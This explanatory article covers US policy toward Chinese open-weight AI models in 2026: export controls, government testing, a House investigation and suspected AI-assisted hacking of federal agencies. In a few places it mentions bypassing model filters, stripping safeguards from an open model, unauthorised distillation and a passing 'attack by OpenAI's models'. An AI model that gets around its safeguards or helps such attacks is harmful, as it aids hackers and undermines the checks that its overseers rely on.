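
Tech.co wrote on June 30 that the US government was concerned about GLM-5.2, probably relying on a single sentence in The Wall Street Journal. Right after describing the launch of Tulongfeng, the Journal wrote, as Mowshowitz quotes it, "Those capabilities have alarmed many national-security officials and CEOs." The sentence does not identify the officials or CEOs, and "those capabilities" could be those of Tulongfeng, GLM-5.2 or AI that finds flaws in general.

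ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), which appears to reprint a New York Post story, repeats the claim without adding a name. It quotes several people, none of them a serving American official.

The concern may still have been real, since officials often speak anonymously and Washington was already worried about AI and hacking. On June 22, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported the warning alongside the excitement over GLM-5.2 but described it as being about AI models in general. It also cited David Sacks, who formerly ran AI policy at the White House and put the American lead over China at six to nine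 months.

CAISI published the first official assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 17, 31 days after the model's weights were released. It placed the model's cyber abilities about four months behind those of American models. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. The assessment did not restrict the model.

Senior officials criticised Chinese AI companies by name that month, but for other reasons. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying American models and training on advanced chips it was not allowed to have. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration could sanction Chinese companies that stole intellectual property this way.

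### The June restrictions on American models

In June, the government's strongest measures were aimed at American models. President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on June 2, two weeks before Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights. Under the order, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), the government asks developers to let it examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Participation is voluntary, and a classified benchmark of cyber ability helps determine which models are covered.

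Soon after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, the Commerce Department placed export controls on both. The administration ruled that no foreign company or individual could use the restricted technology. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic then shut off access for everyone, presumably because it had no quick and reliable way to tell which users were foreign.

The National Security Agency was among the users that lost access. It had been testing the new models and was impressed by them, according to the Journal extracts in Slashdot's *China's AI Matches Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Causing Worry Over US Restrictions*. On June 26, the administration let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some users, which Tech.co described as about 100 businesses and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline longer. It had stronger safeguards, but it was meant for the public, while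 Mythos 5 went back to a small approved group.

OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 on the same day, after officials raised security concerns. The company called the government's case-by-case reviews a temporary measure until the executive order took effect. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime", although the programme in the order was voluntary.

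In the same discussion, Jordan Schneider said that Trump taking Fable 5 offline was the first real global impact he had seen a government have on a model provider. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that Chinese regulators had also delayed releases, by three to six months, in 2023. Since then, he said, they had built a burdensome but orderly system of tests and registration that mostly covered political content.

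### Did the restrictions protect the American lead?

The argument for restrictions starts from the value of the American lead over China. The Financial Times opinion piece *China's own Mythos is coming* calls the new American models the most capable cyberweapons ever built and says that American and allied cybersecurity depends on making that lead as large as possible.

If open Chinese models are four months behind, American companies have about four months to repair the flaws that Mythos finds before anyone can download a model of similar ability. Foreign access to the best American models could shorten that time, because hackers could use the models immediately and rival developers could train their own models on the answers.

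The second worry has some support. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that measures against distillation will probably affect some Chinese labs sooner than limits on computing power, because updates to existing models depend more on training data generated by other models.

Saif Khan, who worked on export restrictions in the Biden administration, told the Journal that it was "a gift to China" to ban Fable while still selling the country the chips it would need to build an equivalent. He wanted the United States to use Mythos and similar models as much as possible to strengthen its defences while it still had the advantage.

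Niels Provos, who used to lead security teams at Google and Stripe, said the restrictions encouraged companies around the world to switch to cheap Chinese models. Axios noted in late June that GLM-5.2 was second only to Fable on a popular ranking for web development. With Fable offline, the Chinese model was the highest-ranked one people could use. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Chinese military hackers were probably "laughing hilariously" at Americans cutting each other off.

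Hed Kovetz, chief executive of the security company Silverfort, warned that if the US government stops the industry from preparing, America will not be ready when Chinese AI reaches the same level, according to Ko, a reporter for the South Korean outlet Newspim.

The critics seem right about Fable 5. Taking it offline removed a useful general tool and probably gave little protection, because it normally passed cybersecurity requests to an older model. The main risk was that someone would bypass its filters and use the abilities of Mythos 5, the same underlying model, but Mowshowitz knew of no prompting method that gave Fable those abilities.

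The case for holding back Mythos itself is stronger. Mowshowitz, who wanted Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol available to everyone, thought that releasing Mythos publicly would be a serious mistake. Khan's argument doesn't require a public release, because defenders can use the model through a programme like Project Glasswing as long as the government doesn't block their access. The June order blocked it for about two weeks, and for longer for anyone outside the approved group of about 100.

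Khan criticised the administration for keeping a finished model from China while allowing exports of hardware that could help train a Chinese one. According to Ko, Sacks warned that the United States would be in danger if it abandoned a strategy built on innovation, infrastructure, energy and exports. That could be an argument for selling American AI abroad as well as chips, so it doesn't really defend the combination Khan criticised.

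### Sanctions on 360 and Zhipu

Both Chinese companies were under US sanctions before their June announcements. The Commerce Department put 360 on its Entity List in 2020, and the Defense Department added the company to its list of Chinese military companies in 2022. Commerce added Zhipu, now Z.ai, and its subsidiaries to the Entity List in 2025. Zhipu said the listing had no basis in fact, according to World Journal's *CNN獨家：黑名單中企智譜 疑用Nvidia晶片練AI*, a Chinese-language account of a CNN investigation.

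The listing bars Zhipu from buying advanced American chips without a licence, but it doesn't stop Americans from downloading a model that Zhipu gives away. It therefore did little to limit the use of GLM-5.2 in the United States, and it had not prevented Zhipu from building the model.

Zhipu may also have gained access to American chips indirectly. On December 4, CNN reported research by Tesari, a Houston intelligence company, that found close ties between Zhipu and Capital Online, a Chinese cloud provider whose computing chips come mostly from Nvidia. CNN did not establish which chips Zhipu had used or whether it had obtained them legally. Zhipu said in its prospectus for a Hong Kong share listing that it had bought no restricted Nvidia chips since August 2023. Both accounts could be true, because Zhipu could have rented time on chips without buying them.

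### The August exemption

By the summer, some officials were considering restrictions on open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory government safety reviews for both open and closed models, and suggested that Chinese models broke American rules. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that open weights help AI develop over the long term and make it more secure. Both had a commercial interest, since cheap open models compete with Anthropic's products and Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run them.

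Defenders of open weights could also point to Hugging Face, which had used GLM-5.2 in July to investigate the attack by OpenAI's models. International Business Times' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) called this an unexpected new data point in the debate.

White House officials told American AI companies at a closed meeting on August 4 that Chinese open-weight models would not have to go through the government's new testing programme. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, attributes this to people familiar with the meeting. The programme's rules were still unpublished and might remain private.

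This was less generous to China than it sounds, because the programme was voluntary and depended on companies handing over models before release. Washington had no obvious way to make Z.ai do that. CAISI could also test any open model once its weights were released, as it had just done with GLM-5.2.

Nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released, so this is the kind of model a government most needs to examine early. The exemption also came ten days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which was close to Mythos Preview in its ability to build exploits. A programme that covered only American closed models would have missed the most important open release of the month.

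Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argued against firm rules more generally, telling a conference in Las Vegas that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. He also said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. Trump was due to host Xi Jinping in Washington less than two months later, which may also have influenced the decision, but Bloomberg's sources did not say this was why the White House chose the exemption.

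Tucker (2026) reported the next day, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, that members of Congress were attacking the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". Companies had made the same complaint. Bessent proposed an independent regulator, modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers, in which the companies would have a large say.

### The House report

The most detailed criticism of Chinese models came from two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China. Their announcement, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), is dated April 29, seven weeks before GLM-5.2's weights came out, so the investigation was not a response to the June headlines. The announcement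 lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax as examples of Chinese developers.

The chairmen published their findings on November 20. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes an investigation into where the models come from, how their developers trained them and how American companies acquire them. Investigators looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

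By November, Zhipu had become central to the argument about hacking. In the foreword, the chairmen cite an American developer's finding in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The finding almost certainly comes from Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner concluded that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They added that a user can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars of computing.

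This evidence is fairly strong, but it concerns a model that arrived about two months after GLM-5.2, so it doesn't show that the June headlines were right.

The chairmen's other main example comes from South Korea, where an attacker breached several large banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. The attack shows that criminals can use open Chinese models, but not that they needed one as capable as Zhipu's.

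An annex covers Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force, the branch of the Chinese military responsible for cyber operations. According to World Journal, the investigation found that people linked to Chinese military hacking units had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times. Such people would have an obvious use for Zhipu's models, but the reported visits alone do not establish what they discussed or whether Zhipu gave them anything it does not give everyone.

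The public annex takes up less than a page, since the next one begins on the same page, but there is also a classified annex. World Journal does not report a reply from Zhipu about the visits.

The chairmen also claim that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Federal agencies had accused Zhipu and other companies in September of stealing trade secrets on an "industrial scale", and Anthropic said that month that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu. These accusations are more specific than Graphistry's suggestion in June that GLM-5.2 might be a copy, but they don't establish how much of the model's ability came from copying.

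### Huawei as a precedent

The foreword compares Chinese AI models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the two companies in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think AI will be harder to remove, because people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

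They have a point about tracing models. The comparison works less well for dependence on a supplier. A telephone company needs spare parts and updates from Huawei. A hospital that has downloaded GLM-5.2 under its permissive licence can keep using it even if Z.ai closes, though it might still depend on Z.ai for better models later.

Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, called the chairmen's treatment of security risks "a bit handwavy". The chairmen warn that ordinary evaluations may miss problems in Chinese models, but Uren replied that this is presumably true of any AI system. He thought the companies in the inquiry were already taking sensible precautions. DoorDash, for example, treats its models' output as untrusted and checks the files for tampering.

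Uren thought the bigger danger was that China would win the market because its models are good enough and much cheaper. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token. In August, 60 per cent of the American requests that passed through OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of which were Chinese.

### What the chairmen want to ban and build

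The report makes 12 recommendations. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the chairmen want the government to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, adds that they want systematic testing of Chinese models and an AI "bill of materials", which lists the models inside a product. Neither account mentions a ban on ordinary private use, so a company like Airbnb could presumably keep its Chinese model for most purposes.

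The government had already partly imposed the first of these bans. On October 19, in the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed a Department of Homeland Security order banning DeepSeek's technology from the systems of all federal civilian agencies. The chairmen want to extend such restrictions to other Chinese developers. Officials had not been very consistent about avoiding Chinese AI. Reuters reported in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

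The chairmen also propose a national programme to build American open-weight models. Developers would get public computing power, shared testing facilities and legal access to the leading American models for training, and federal agencies would buy the resulting models. Uren considered this the one great idea in the report, but expected OpenAI and Anthropic to lobby hard against the provision for training on their models, which would in effect legalise distillation for American competitors.

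This programme responds to Provos's June complaint. A ban leaves a company that dislikes American prices or restrictions with nothing to use, but a good American open model would give it an alternative. Hackers could also use that model, so the programme would do more to reduce dependence on China than to prevent misuse.

### Action since November

The administration has been reluctant to restrict Chinese models directly. In November, the Treasury and the White House science office discussed making American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The aim was to discourage use of the models without rules that might anger the industry or Beijing. It was unclear how much support the plan had.

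The government has been more willing to act on computing power. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 extends chip controls to certain data centres outside China that provide large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies over the internet. In guidance on December 1, the department said some operators already doing this must get permission by February 17, 2027, to continue.

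Reuters reported, according to VOA, that Zhipu's next major model, GLM-5.5, was due in November but is behind schedule. One source told Reuters that the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The restrictions probably don't explain the whole delay, since they took effect in the month the model was due and give some existing operators until February.

Moonshot looks more vulnerable than Zhipu. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. Zhipu has been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips, which may reduce the effect.

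Chan expects the rule to matter most for pretraining, the very large first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. That would slow the next generation of Chinese models, but it might do much less to prevent an improvement like the one from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai says came entirely from further training of the same base model. Khan's preferred tool is therefore probably better at protecting a general lead in AI than at stopping a Chinese company from teaching an existing model to build exploits.

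In December, news reports said for the first time that American officials suspected hackers had used Zhipu's models against US government agencies. The New York Times reported on December 4 that hackers tied to China were suspected of using Artex, a tool that automates attacks, to breach systems used by the CIA, the FBI and other agencies. According to World Journal, CNN reported that officials suspect the hackers' tools used Zhipu's models, among others.

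The public evidence for the accusation is limited. An FBI alert of November 13 lists Zhipu's models among several that Artex can use, but Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reports that the alert did not connect the tool to the government breaches or attribute them to China. The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the allegations. According to Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*, the tool makes large numbers of attempts to exploit known, unpatched flaws in its targets. Such attacks do not require a model that can match Mythos at finding new flaws.

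Trump played the matter down, telling Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us." Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, described the news as "a call to action" in The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. He wanted the administration to rebuild CISA, which helps defend civilian government networks. The agency has lost staff to job cuts and has had no Senate-confirmed leader for nearly two years.
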